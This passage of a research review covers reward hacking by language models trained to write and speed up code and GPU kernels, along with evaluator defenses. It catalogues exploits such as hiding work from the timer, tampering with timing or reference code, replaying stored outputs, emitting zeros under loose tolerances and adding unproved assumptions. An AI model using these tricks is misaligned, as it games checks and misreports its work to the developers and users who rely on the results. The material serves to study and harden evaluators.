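A rate measured on a sample applies only to the policy that generated the sample, and the next update changes that policy. If 1 in 10,000 passing programs uses a new shortcut, a sample of 300 will miss it 97% of the time. If each update raises the shortcut's odds by 50%, a quarter of passing programs will use it after 20 updates.

Measured rates of cheating have both fallen and risen during training. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) reports that the share of exploiting kernels fell from about 20% to 3% during training with a check for exploits. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), reinforcement learning in an environment that allowed cheating raised Qwen3-8B's rate of cheating on a separate coding benchmark from 3% to 17%. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) describes a related problem in which a fuzzer guided by feedback becomes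 more likely to find a given error over time, which biases estimates of the remaining risk. A check that finds no exploits therefore needs repeating as training continues.

The fastest programs that pass the tests are also more likely to be wrong than a random passing program. If 1% of passing programs are wrong and every wrong one is faster than every correct one, the fastest of eight is wrong 7.7% of the time, and the fastest of 64 is wrong 47% of the time. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), some early runs had reported speedups above 1,000-fold, which came from exploiting the benchmark. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a training system that calls a separate checking model whenever the reward jumps. The loop should keep one refutation rate for random passing programs and another for the fastest program in each group, because anyone who plans to use only the best program from a long search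 needs the second rate.

An incomplete verifier misses some wrong programs, so the share of programs that are wrong can be higher than the share it refutes. If it finds only a fifth of the wrong programs, a 1% limit on refutations is a 5% limit on wrong programs. This assumes that the sampled programs contain the same mix of errors as the ones used to measure the verifier. The verifier may also miss a whole class of errors. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* describes two generated kernels that left out the work and still passed because of KernelBench's loose tolerance. The benchmark's second check, which scans the code for forbidden library calls, also missed them because they called no library.

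Code coverage can indicate that a fuzzer's search stopped too early. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) use the share of past inputs that reached code no other input did to estimate the chance that the next input will reach new code. If 30 of 1,000 inputs did so, the estimate is 3%, and more fuzzing is worthwhile. A low estimate is weaker evidence that a candidate is correct, since the `popcntl` program from the STOKE tutorial runs the same instruction on inputs it gets right and inputs it gets wrong.

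### Checks that stay outside the loop

Once a check affects the reward, the policy can adapt to it. Some checks should therefore only measure the system, and their results should never enter the reward, the prompt or the test suite.

A second verifier is most useful if it works differently from the first. Zhang and colleagues had two language models read the code of 453 kernels that had beaten PyTorch and passed the stronger hidden tests. Both models flagged six kernels, of which four were hacks and two were legitimate specializations for one array shape. Claude alone flagged eight more, which used incorrect algebra but stayed within tolerance on the hidden inputs. GPT alone flagged 34, mostly over "not a number" values and other edge cases. Reading the code exposed at least 12 faulty kernels, or 2.6%, that had passed the tests, though people still had to check the flags.

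The gap can be much larger. Ma and colleagues took model-written solutions that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and submitted them to the contest site LeetCode. LeetCode's tests rejected 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

Planted faults like KernelMutate's can measure the verifier itself, because the number planted is known. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) argues that the number of undetected planted faults is an ordinal measure of the real defects that remain. That number can rank two verifiers but doesn't give the number of real errors. The faults should go into programs the policy has written recently. If they go into the same programs every time, the verifier will keep scoring high even when it can no longer analyse the policy's new code.

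Held-out inputs check whether a program is correct beyond the tests used to build it. Aguilar Martín rescored 650 generated simulators that had perfectly matched their training runs. On a fresh random sample of the same size, 40 failed, 39 of them only where the omitted rule applied. A faulty program can still pass if neither sample contains the rare event that exposes it. If the event occurs in a run with probability r, two independent samples of 40 runs both miss it with probability (1 − r)<sup>80</sup>, so the second sample helps only as much as 40 more random tests.

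Four of the simulators, written for a pendulum, contained a barrier that the real system lacked. Three passed the training runs, the fresh sample and another 100 random runs. Only a systematic grid of positions, speeds and actions exposed all four, with between 131 and 280 errors each, because it covered regions that random runs hardly ever reach.

Inputs from actual use can expose such errors with less effort. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, a companion study of games, Aguilar Martín (2026) built a faulty program that lost every game but made no errors in 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games. Replacing one of those games with one played by a competent planner exposed four errors in 8,190 checks. The equivalent for an optimizer is to record inputs from the workloads on which people will run the faster program.

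If a held-out input refutes a candidate, adding that input to the suite is often right. It then becomes an ordinary test, and a new input has to replace it in the held-out set.

### Two runs with the same refutation rate

The invented log below compares two training runs. In each round, the verifier checks 100 recent programs with planted faults and 300 programs chosen at random from those that passed the test suite. A slower check then tests those 300 on held-out inputs.

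| Round | Passers refuted, both runs | Planted faults found, run A | Wrong by second check, run A | Planted faults found, run B | Wrong by second check, run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 90 | 40 | 90 | 40 |
| 2 | 15 | 91 | 17 | 80 | 19 |
| 3 | 6 | 90 | 7 | 50 | 13 |
| 4 | 2 | 92 | 2 | 20 | 14 |
| 5 | 0 | 91 | 0 | 8 | 21 |

The verifier's refutations fall from 36 to 0 in both runs, so that column alone can't distinguish them. In run A, the verifier still finds 91 of 100 planted faults in the last round and the second check finds no errors, so the suite has probably converged for the current policy. The upper limit on wrong passers is about 1.1%, allowing for the planted faults that the verifier misses.

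In run B, the verifier no longer works reliably on the programs the policy now writes. It finds only 8 of the planted faults, perhaps because the policy has moved to a style of code that makes the verifier time out. With so few detections, up to 12% of the programs that pass could be wrong despite 300 clean results, and the second check finds that 7% are. The number of wrong programs fell until round 3 and then rose, while the refutation rate kept improving.

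The developer of run B should pause training when the planted-fault score drops in round 3, and repair or replace the verifier before continuing. The 21 programs from round 5 are a good starting point for this work, since each comes with an input that the verifier failed to find. The developer can add those inputs to the suite once they pass the validity checks.

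## Exploits that no added test input will catch

Some programs appear faster than they are while returning the right answer on every input. No counterexample exists for them, so neither a larger test suite nor a complete verifier would reject them. In the first training runs of *CUDA-L1*, 82 of 250 generated programs moved work onto extra GPU streams, which are queues of operations that can run in parallel. The timer measured only the main stream, so it stopped while the others were still running. By the time the evaluator compared the outputs, the work had finished and the answers were right. The reported speedup was 18-fold, although the computation was no faster. *CUDA-L1* tests each program on 1,000 random inputs instead of KernelBench's five, but adding inputs cannot expose this timing error.

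### A program does more than return an output

CEGIS assumes that a candidate is a function from inputs to outputs. A program that runs inside an evaluator also interacts with the process that measures it. Let s stand for the state of that process, including its memory, its timer and anything left over from earlier calls. One run is then

$$(x, s) \;\to\; (y, t, s'),$$

where x is the input, y the output, t the measured time and s′ the state that the program leaves behind. A test suite varies x and checks y. An exploit can distort t or s′ and still return the right y for every x.

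STOKE and Souper largely avoid this problem because their searches estimate a candidate's speed from its instructions, whereas a reward for measured speed depends on a clock that the candidate could influence.

| What the program does | Could a new test input expose it? | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Returns wrong outputs for untested values or shapes | Yes, if the input is allowed | Add the input |
| Returns zeros where the right answers are tiny | Only if the input produces larger answers | Change the comparison rule |
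| Hides work from the timer | No | Wait for all work to finish before stopping the clock |
| Tampers with the timer or the reference program | No | Run them in a separate process |
| Reuses a stored result in the timed runs | Not if the timed runs repeat one input | Change the input for every timed run and check each output |
| Calls the original implementation | No | Inspect the code, or pay nothing for matching the original |

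The ReLU shortcut that Zhang and colleagues exposed with negative numbers belongs in the first row, but many exploits do not. *SOL-ExecBench* flagged 589 agent submissions, of which 134 tampered with the timing functions, 100 hid work on other streams and 67 replayed stored outputs. Better test inputs would have caught none of these, which make up just over half of the flagged submissions. Most of the others reduced the numerical precision, which the right input can expose.

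Similar exploits occur outside GPU code. Shetty and Jain (2025) examined attempts by recent models to speed up existing software and found that 18% were exploits that passed the correctness tests. The 18% includes both stored results and programs fitted too closely to the test inputs, so it doesn't show how many of the exploits a larger suite would have caught.

### Hidden work and stored results

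*CUDA-L1* now waits for the extra streams to finish before it stops the timer. *SOL-ExecBench* forbids extra streams and also checks for extra threads. The ban on extra streams excludes some legitimate optimizations, which its developers accept because large kernels usually gain little from running concurrently.

Some programs returned an object that looked like an array but computed its contents only when the evaluator compared it with the right answer, after the timing had ended. Both projects now require programs to return an ordinary array.

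Stored results are harder to rule out. A timing loop runs the same call many times, so a program can compute the answer once and return a copy afterward. *SOL-ExecBench* copies the input to a new memory address before each run, which defeats programs that recognize an input by its address. A program that recognizes the values can still reuse its answer, and the benchmark relies on a language model to detect this in the code. To expose such a program by testing, the evaluator would have to call it on two different inputs in sequence and time the second call.

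Another approach, used by *RealisticTritonBench* (2026), is to run each kernel inside a working language-model server. The next operation needs the kernel's output immediately, so hidden work either adds to the response time or produces wrong answers. *CANN Bench* (2026) reports the same kinds of exploit for Ascend AI processors, and one that moves the computation to the CPU.

### When the right answer comes from the wrong place

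The comparison with the reference program can also go wrong. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model to write GPU kernels and found that KernelBench's evaluator ran the reference program first, then let the candidate's output occupy the same memory. That memory still held the right answer, so a kernel that computed only part of its output passed. Stanford Scaling Intelligence lists the extreme case, in which a kernel passes without doing anything. New inputs don't help because the reference program fills the memory with the right answers to those too.

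Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the candidate first. But *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that depends on that order. The candidate overwrites its input, the reference program then reads the damaged input, and their outputs match. Running each program in its own process with its own copy of the input prevents both problems.

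### Calls to the original implementation

In early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, Baronio and colleagues often saw the model copy the PyTorch program or call it as a fallback. Their reward was 0.3 for a correct program plus its speedup, so a copy received about 1.3. If the other 15 programs in a group of 16 fail, GRPO gives the copy an advantage of √15, or about 3.9. They switched to a stronger model, which succeeds often enough to get rewards without copying or falling back on PyTorch, and gave zero reward to any program that contained PyTorch's own operators or certain Python keywords, such as `try`. Checking for keywords takes little compute, but it also rejects legitimate programs that use them.

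*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) reports six variants, all of which leave the real work to PyTorch. Some programs defined a kernel and never called it. Others ran a kernel that only copied the result or added zero to an array. An automatic check follows the code from its entry point and gives zero reward if it reaches no custom kernel. This catches kernels that are never called, but not those that run without doing useful work. It would also miss a kernel in a branch that never executes, because it only looks for the kernel's name. For these cases, Tehrani and colleagues use GPT-5 as a judge.

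Unlike hidden work, a call to the original doesn't falsify the output or the measured time. Someone who only wants the fastest equivalent program has no reason to object to a library call. It becomes an exploit when the task demands a new kernel, or when a program can earn a reward by merely matching the original. Rewarding only programs that are faster than the original would remove the incentive without requiring anyone to inspect the code, but most rewards would then be zero early in training, when few programs beat the original.

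### When a page of zeros passes

A tolerance that is too loose is a borderline case, because a counterexample exists but the usual inputs don't reveal it. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* found that an array of zeros passes KernelBench's comparison on 4 of 60 problems with the 16-bit tolerance of 0.01, and on 2 with the 32-bit tolerance of 0.0001.

One of these is the large softmax problem mentioned earlier, where the outputs in each row add up to 1 and are therefore tiny on average for any input. One generated kernel filled 0.3% of its output and scored a 283-fold speedup. Another cut each row into 384 pieces and applied softmax to each piece separately, so its rows added up to 384. It scored a 1.7-fold speedup, and for two days the researchers considered it their best result.

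More inputs of the same scale would not have helped. Tripling the usual inputs still leaves every correct output below 0.00001. Two of the other affected problems divide by a norm, which cancels any scaling. An unusual row, with one number at 20 and the rest between 0 and 1, does expose the zeros because the correct output for the 20 is 0.999. But a kernel could then compute only the outputs above about 0.01 and leave the rest at zero.

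The better repair is a comparison that divides the error by the size of the right answer. The paper uses

$$\frac{\lVert c - t \rVert}{\lVert t \rVert} < 0.02,$$

where c is the candidate's output, t is the target's, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares over the whole array. For an array of zeros this ratio is exactly 1, however small the right answers are. The new rule is stricter than KernelBench's where the right answers are small. For 32-bit outputs close to 1 it is much looser, because KernelBench allows an error of only about 0.0002 there, so an evaluator should apply both rules. The new one also needs an exception for problems whose correct output is zero.

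The paper also recommends checking how much of the output a kernel has written and whether known properties hold, such as softmax rows adding up to 1. According to the paper, any one of the three checks catches both kernels. That looks wrong for the kernel that worked in pieces, which apparently filled its whole output and so would pass the check on how much was written. *SOL-ExecBench* has a narrower rule that rejects all-zero outputs, which would have missed both kernels.

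### Turning the loop on the evaluator

Most of these repairs change the evaluator, and developers usually make them by hand after someone notices an exploit. Zhong and colleagues automated the process with a "hacker-fixer loop". It resembles CEGIS, with the evaluator as the candidate and an exploit as the counterexample. One language model, the hacker, tries to earn the reward without doing the task. A second, the fixer, edits the evaluator to block the exploit. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the loop keeps the edit only if the solver passes.

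Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on KernelBench's 100 single-operation problems, with Gemini 3 Flash as hacker and fixer. They let the hacker read the evaluator's code, which exposed weaknesses that attempts without access missed. One attack slowed down the PyTorch program instead of speeding up the kernel, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862x. Models without access to the code never found this trick in 49 attempts on the same problem. The fixers also shared their repairs across problems.

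They then tested the evaluator against attacks from a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some attacks came with hints about published exploits.

| Evaluator | Successful attacks with hints | Successful attacks without hints | Legitimate solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Final output of the loop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Final output with two rules relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |

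The loop's own result was useless, because an evaluator that rejects every program also blocks every attack. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had used the reference program as the solver. That program never compiles a custom kernel, so the fixer had no evidence that one of its rules broke the standard way of compiling one. They then showed the fixer a legitimate program that failed, and it relaxed the two rules responsible. Relaxing the same two rules in the round 5 evaluator raised the success rate of attacks without hints from 0% to 61%. By round 8, other defences had made those rules unnecessary.

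The zeros in the last row come from a single problem, matrix multiplication, although all the problems share the same evaluator. With 49 attacks and no successes, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 6%. The attackers also received no feedback from the evaluator, whereas a policy in training gets a reward for every attempt.

A language model served as the solver on 77 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench. The success rate of attacks without hints fell from 39% to 17%, but the share of legitimate attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, the fixer compared a program's gradients with a reference, and this check also rejected legitimate solutions that had changed the formula slightly.

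### Isolation first, then repairs

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) moved the evaluator into a separate environment before starting the loop and measured kernel times from outside the program's process. After each repair, the evaluator also had to accept a stored collection of legitimate solutions and one fresh attempt. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on 53 KernelBench problems.

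| Attacking model | Can it read the evaluator's code? | Original | After isolation | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 85.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 93.1% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 50.9% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 95.6% | 96.9% | 62.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 98.1% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 64.2% | 74.2% | 44.0% |

Isolation provided nearly all the protection against attackers who could not read the code. It did little against attackers who could, and the loop helped only partly against them. Legitimate attempts still passed 91% to 98% of the time, within two percentage points of the original rates.

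A single repair is rarely enough, as in one problem that asks for the mean along one dimension of an array. After the fixer had protected the reference program and its saved answers, the hacker wrote a program that returned correct results during the correctness check and zeros during timing. The fixer then made the evaluator check every timed output. The hacker's next program computed the right answer once and stored it, which worked because every timed run used the same input. The fixer responded by giving each run a new input. Each input takes up about 8 gigabytes, so the evaluator has to create and delete them one at a time.

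Like any finite test suite, the stored solutions can miss cases. In a Terminal Bench task, a repair accepted all 11 but rejected a legitimate program from a fresh attempt because the program needed a file that the repair had excluded. The fixer then corrected the repair.

A policy in training may have learned the evaluator's code even if its prompt doesn't include it, since many benchmarks publish theirs. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues faced this problem in live kernel-writing competitions with public evaluation code, which they describe in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*. Their system, KernelGuard, combines fixed rules and a check for physically impossible speeds with a language model that looks for new exploits. When the model flags one with high confidence, the system turns the finding into a fixed rule that takes little compute to run. After KernelGuard was introduced,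 the share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% of 141,800 to 0.37% of 40,998. Those rates include only detected exploits, so an exploit that also evades the new checks is counted as a legitimate submission.

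## What stronger tests have done to training

A stricter test suite makes the reward more accurate, but the trained model may not write better programs as a result. This can be tested directly by training the same model with weaker and stronger tests and comparing the results on new problems. Several studies have done something close to this, with reported gains ranging from almost nothing to a few percentage points.

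### Three tests or a hundred

The cleanest comparison is *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (July 2026), a preregistered experiment whose author fixed the problems, the number of runs and the criterion for the main result before training began. It used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. In one condition, a program earned the reward by passing the problem's original tests, an average of 3.1 per problem. In the other, it had to pass a separate set of automatically generated tests, an average of 105.4 per problem. Everything else was the same, including the random seeds. Each condition had five runs of 400 steps, and the trained models were then evaluated on 292 new problems using the generated kind of test.

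The models trained on the original tests collected 8.37 percentage points more reward than the others, but passed only 0.20 points less often on the new problems. The 95% upper limit on the difference in pass rate is 0.75 points, half the preset margin of 1.5 points.

That limit is less reassuring because training raised the pass rate on new problems by only about two points in both conditions, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the benefit. On the other hand, the models trained in the stricter condition scored only slightly higher, even though the scoring used the same kind of test as their training, which should have favored them.

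The paper counts a program as a false positive if it passes the original tests and fails the generated ones. The Qwen runs rewarded 2,821 such programs. An audit of all 2,821 found that 1,342, or 47.57%, were truly wrong. The plausible range is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because a few problems supplied many of the programs. In the remaining cases, the generated tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the problem didn't allow, assumed a different convention or ran into resource limits. Under an earlier version of the audit's rules, the share of truly wrong programs was 68.84%, but it fell as the audit uncovered more faults in the tests. For two other small models, the shares were 45.37% and 62.78%.

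A low-compute check before training predicted where the false positives would appear. The check sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the generated ones. On the 77 problems where it found a weakness, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training were false positives by the paper's definition, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. About half of all false positives came from 18 problems. An optimizer with little time for verification could use the same check to decide which targets to verify most thoroughly.

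### Why the wrong programs did not spread

The share of false positives among rewarded programs rose only from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. New 800-step runs with the two other models showed no growth either, although for one of them a four-point rise would have gone undetected about 63% of the time. Training seems to have rewarded errors that the models were already making, without teaching them to look for new ones. For 9 of 11 persistent errors, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained model's false positives as among the trained model's.

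The form of the reward helps explain this, because a wrong program that passes earns 1, the same as a correct one. When a group contains both, GRPO makes both more likely by the same amount. Training favors the wrong programs as a class only when every passing program in the group is wrong, which happened in 11.9% of the Qwen groups with at least one passing program.

A speed reward removes this equality. Suppose a group of eight programs has four correct ones, each with a speedup of 1.1, as well as two wrong ones that pass the tests and two that fail. The table gives the advantage of each kind of program under three rewards.

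| Reward | Correct | Wrong but passing | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for any program that passes | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Speedup, with the wrong programs at 1.5 | +0.31 | +1.03 | −1.66 |
| Speedup, with the wrong programs at 10 | −0.48 | +1.72 | −0.76 |

In the second row, training reinforces a wrong program more than three times as strongly as a correct one. In the third row, it discourages the correct programs. The preregistered experiment covers only the first row, so its finding that false positives did not grow can't be assumed to hold for a speed reward.

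The experiment had other limits too. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the problems were short functions that offer few opportunities for elaborate shortcuts. The stronger suite was larger but fixed, so it included no tests aimed at mistakes that appeared later in training. A suite that grew during training might have had a different effect.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* also reviews work on other kinds of error. Random errors in up to 15% of rewards do little harm because they average out over many attempts. A weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, so its errors don't average out. In one set of arithmetic experiments, researchers deliberately added systematic false positives, and the results ranged from a plateau in learning to a collapse. The small gap on MBPP therefore doesn't generalize to all persistent errors.

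### Tests that evolved before training

EvolveCoder (Ruan and colleagues, March 2026) reports a larger benefit. Its tests grew over three rounds before the policy's training began. They targeted programs written by eight models, including Qwen3-4B, which the team then trained separately on the data from each round.

| Training data | Problems | Tests per problem | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
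| None | – | – | 44.8 |
| Round 0 | 18,803 | 10.8 | 46.6 |
| Round 1 | 20,867 | 20.9 | 47.2 |
| Round 2 | 21,412 | 28.4 | 48.5 |
| Round 3 | 21,642 | 35.0 | 49.0 |

The headline gain of 4.2 points compares the final model with the untrained one. Training on the initial tests accounts for 1.8 points, which leaves 2.4 for the three rounds of refinement. Even that may overstate the effect of better tests, because the data set also grew. Each round discarded problems that had too few useful tests or that nearly every sampled program solved. As the tests improved, more problems survived, and the last data set had 15% more of them than the first. The table also gives a single score per round with no margin of error, though the steady rise makes pure chance less likely to explain the gain.

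The separate benchmarks bring this result closer to the preregistered one. On EvalPlus, which consists of short functions and includes MBPP itself, refinement raised the score by only 0.7 points, from 88.3 to 89.0. On LiveCodeBench, which has harder contest problems, the gain was 3.7 points. Better tests may matter more on problems where a program can be nearly right in many ways.

Stronger tests could also help training in a way other than rewarding fewer wrong programs. When every program in a group passes, the policy learns nothing from the problem. A harder test that some of them fail gives it a difference to learn from. Ruan and colleagues cite this as one of their motives, but their experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The same uncertainty applies to the 3.4-point gain in correctness that Chambon and colleagues got from the larger test suite in DMC-Optim.

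### Test writers that train alongside the policy

*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (September 2026) trains one model both to solve problems and to write tests that expose wrong solutions. The tests target the model's recent mistakes, so they change throughout training. However, the reward for solving problems depends only on the tests that came with the data set. The new tests are used to train the model at writing tests and, after training, to choose among several attempts at a problem.

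An ablation with a 1.5-billion-parameter model separates the two skills. The scores are percentages of contest problems solved in the TACO collection.

| Skills trained | One attempt | Best of 16, chosen with the model's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.63 | 5.78 |
| Writing programs | 11.16 | 11.92 |
| Writing tests | 7.85 | 15.35 |
| Both | 12.31 | 20.52 |

Learning to write tests made the model slightly better at solving problems and much better at recognizing a correct solution. The adversarial stage improved only its ability to recognize correct solutions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without that stage solved 24.23% of problems in one attempt, compared with 24.09% for one trained with the full method. With 16 attempts and a public test as an additional filter, the model trained without the stage solved 36.70% and the one trained with the full method solved 39.40%.

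The paper also gives a bound on choosing the wrong program. Suppose there are N candidates, at least one of them correct, and K independent tests. Let α be the share of tests with a wrong expected output, and δ the smallest share of tests that correctly expose any one wrong candidate. If δ is larger than α, the candidate that passes the most tests is wrong with probability at most

$$(N-1)\,e^{-K(\delta-\alpha)^2/2}.$$

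With 16 candidates and a difference of 0.3, the bound falls below 5% at 127 tests. Program optimization is easier because the target supplies the expected outputs. This makes α zero for valid inputs, so one failure is enough to reject a candidate. The chance that any of 15 wrong candidates survives is then at most 15 × 0.7<sup>K</sup>, which falls below 5% at 16 tests.

Two related systems also generate tests during training. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards tests for being accurate and for telling correct programs from wrong ones. According to the survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), it still relies on known correct tests to label its programs. New tests have more influence in *ACE* (2026), where a single model alternates between writing programs and writing inputs that break them, and the results determine which programs go into the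 next round of fine-tuning.

In Code-A1, the new tests directly change the policy's reward. A program's reward is the average of its pass rate on old tests from the Mistake Book and its pass rate on tests written specifically for that program. Two programs in the same group can therefore face different new tests, which makes their rewards less comparable than in the loop described earlier. Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and report that they match or exceed models trained on human-written tests. This is encouraging, but the comparison changes the source, number and growth of the tests together, so it can't show how much the growth contributed.

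### Genetic programming with counterexamples

Researchers combined search with a growing test suite well before language models. Genetic programming keeps a population of programs, changes and recombines the better ones, and ranks the results by a score called the fitness function. In *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking* (2014), part of this score comes from tests that a solver produced by finding counterexamples to earlier candidates.

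In one example, the program has to compute the average of two whole numbers, rounded down, without overflow. An early candidate added the numbers first, and the solver refuted it with large inputs. In 8-bit arithmetic, for instance, 200 + 100 wraps around to 44, giving an average of 22 instead of 150. A later candidate avoided the overflow but was wrong when both inputs were odd, an error the solver exposed with its second counterexample. Halving each number before adding has this fault, since 3 and 5 become 1 and 2, which add up to 3 instead of 4.

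As in STOKE, the tests guided the search and a proof guaranteed the final result.

Krawiec, Błądek and Swan named this approach counterexample-driven genetic programming in 2017. *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021) lists a later version that works without formal specifications. This work is a precedent for search under a changing score, but a population of programs for one task is very different from a policy whose learned tendencies carry over between tasks. A counterexample can remove a bad program from the population without changing the tendency that produced it.

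### Rewarding proofs

A training system can reward programs for passing a verifier instead of relying on improved tests. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Dafny and with Nagini, a verifier for Python. The model is given a specification and writes a program and the hints the verifier needs to prove it correct. A typical hint is a loop invariant, a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop. The model can call the verifier and revise its work over up to 20 turns.

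The verifier breaks each proof into smaller claims, called obligations, and reports which ones it could not prove. The main part of the reward is

$$s = \Omega - A - 3P + 2V.$$

Here Ω is the weighted share of obligations proved, between 0 and 1. A is 1 if the program altered the specification, P is 1 if it assumes something it should prove, and V is 1 if the whole proof succeeds legitimately. The list of obligations comes from the task, so the model can't raise Ω by adding easy ones.

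The penalties come from an integrity audit that can overrule the verifier. One check extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original. This catches specifications that guarantee less than the original or exclude difficult inputs. The other check looks for constructs that make the verifier accept a claim without proof. An honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1, a changed specification at most 0, submitting nothing −1.5, and an unproved assumption at most −2.

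The audit was necessary. In one episode, the specification was impossible to satisfy, so the model added an unchecked assumption, and the verifier accepted the program. After the audit rejected it, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass. At the start of training on the Dafny tasks, 10% to 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on model size. The failure rate fell to nearly zero for the largest model. However, the check for assumptions relies on a list of forbidden constructs, so it has the same weakness as evaluators' fixed rules against timing exploits.

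The ablation compares this reward with two alternatives on DafnyBench, using a model with 35 billion parameters. In proof repair, the program is already correct and the model only has to supply the hints.

| Training signal | Proof repair | Program and proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| 1 for a complete proof, otherwise 0 | 75.2% | 71.0% |
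| Graded reward with audit | 76.7% | 93.5% |

The graded reward helped most when the model had to write both the program and the proof, plausibly because an all-or-nothing reward gives no information when every attempt in a group fails. Ma and colleagues chose the best checkpoint using the same held-out problems on which they report its score, so all the trained scores are probably somewhat too high, but this bias is unlikely to explain a difference of 22.5 points.

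Updating the policy took more than half of each training step, which lasted about an hour on 32 GPUs. Most verifier calls ran in parallel with program generation. Frequent verification therefore looks more practical than one would expect from the number of calls, at least for programs of this size.

A proof covers only the code given to the verifier, though. In another experiment, the model had to fix a real software project and prove a separate Python model of the required behavior. At the last evaluation, 87.2% of the proofs succeeded, but only 72.5% of the fixes passed the project's hidden tests. At least 14.7% of the attempts therefore had a valid proof but a fix that failed the hidden tests.

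For an optimizer, the specification would be that the new program matches the target on every allowed input. A complete proof would then remove false positives without any tests. But both programs must be in a language the verifier can handle, which rules out most GPU kernels for now. The reward also doesn't depend on speed. A training system could safely add a speed bonus by multiplying the speedup by V, so that a program without a proof gets no reward for being fast.

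### Is hardening worth the trouble?

The argument against hardening a test suite is strongest when the reward depends only on correctness. In the preregistered experiment, training with more than thirty times as many tests barely changed the model's ability, and about half of the programs that failed those tests were not actually wrong. Writing and checking the tests takes effort that could go into better problems or more training. Ruan and colleagues found a larger gain, but part of it may come from harder problems.

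This argument is weaker for program optimization. Ordinary training discards the programs a model writes for practice and measures success by the model's later performance on other problems. An optimizer often delivers the program with the highest reward, so an error in the reward can put a wrong program directly into somebody's software. The audits of accepted GPU kernels described earlier found that such errors are common. Hardening the tests would be worthwhile for optimization even if it left the model's general ability unchanged.

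A speed reward also adds an incentive to skip work, as the advantage table above shows, and a program that skips work is rewarded every time if the tests miss it. The experiments with a correctness reward could not measure this effect, because skipping work earned a program nothing. It seems reasonable to expect hardening the tests to help more under a speed reward, but no experiment has yet measured a larger benefit.

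Language models can help harden test suites only up to a point. In an exploratory part of *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro read programs without running them and judged how likely each was to be wrong. Given one wrong and one correct program, it ranked them in the right order about 89% of the time when a small model had written them, but 62% of the time when it had written them itself. A second model did no better on DeepSeek's programs, which suggests that their errors were harder to spot, rather than that DeepSeek was biased towards its own work. The test covered only two models and simple problems. If the pattern holds more widely, a model that finds counterexamples easily at the start of training may find far fewer as the policy improves.

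The table compares the main training studies on the three features that a growing suite for a speed reward would need.

| Study | Counterexamples to candidates | New tests change the policy's reward during training | Speed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* | No | No | No |
| Ruan and colleagues | Yes, against a fixed pool of programs | No, the tests grew beforehand | No |
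| *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* | Yes | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes, until programs pass them | No |
| Ma and colleagues | No, the verifier reports unproved claims | No | No |
| SuperCoder | No | No | Yes |
| Chambon and colleagues | No | No | Yes |

None of these studies combines all three. Code-A1 comes closest, but its counterexamples come from a language model and its reward ignores speed.

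An experiment to fill the gap would need at least three conditions with the same model, targets and speed reward: a small fixed suite, a growing suite, and a fixed suite as large as the growing one becomes. Without the third condition, any benefit from the growing suite could be due to having more tests. The most useful result would be the share of the fastest passing programs that are wrong, as judged by a separate verifier not used in training.
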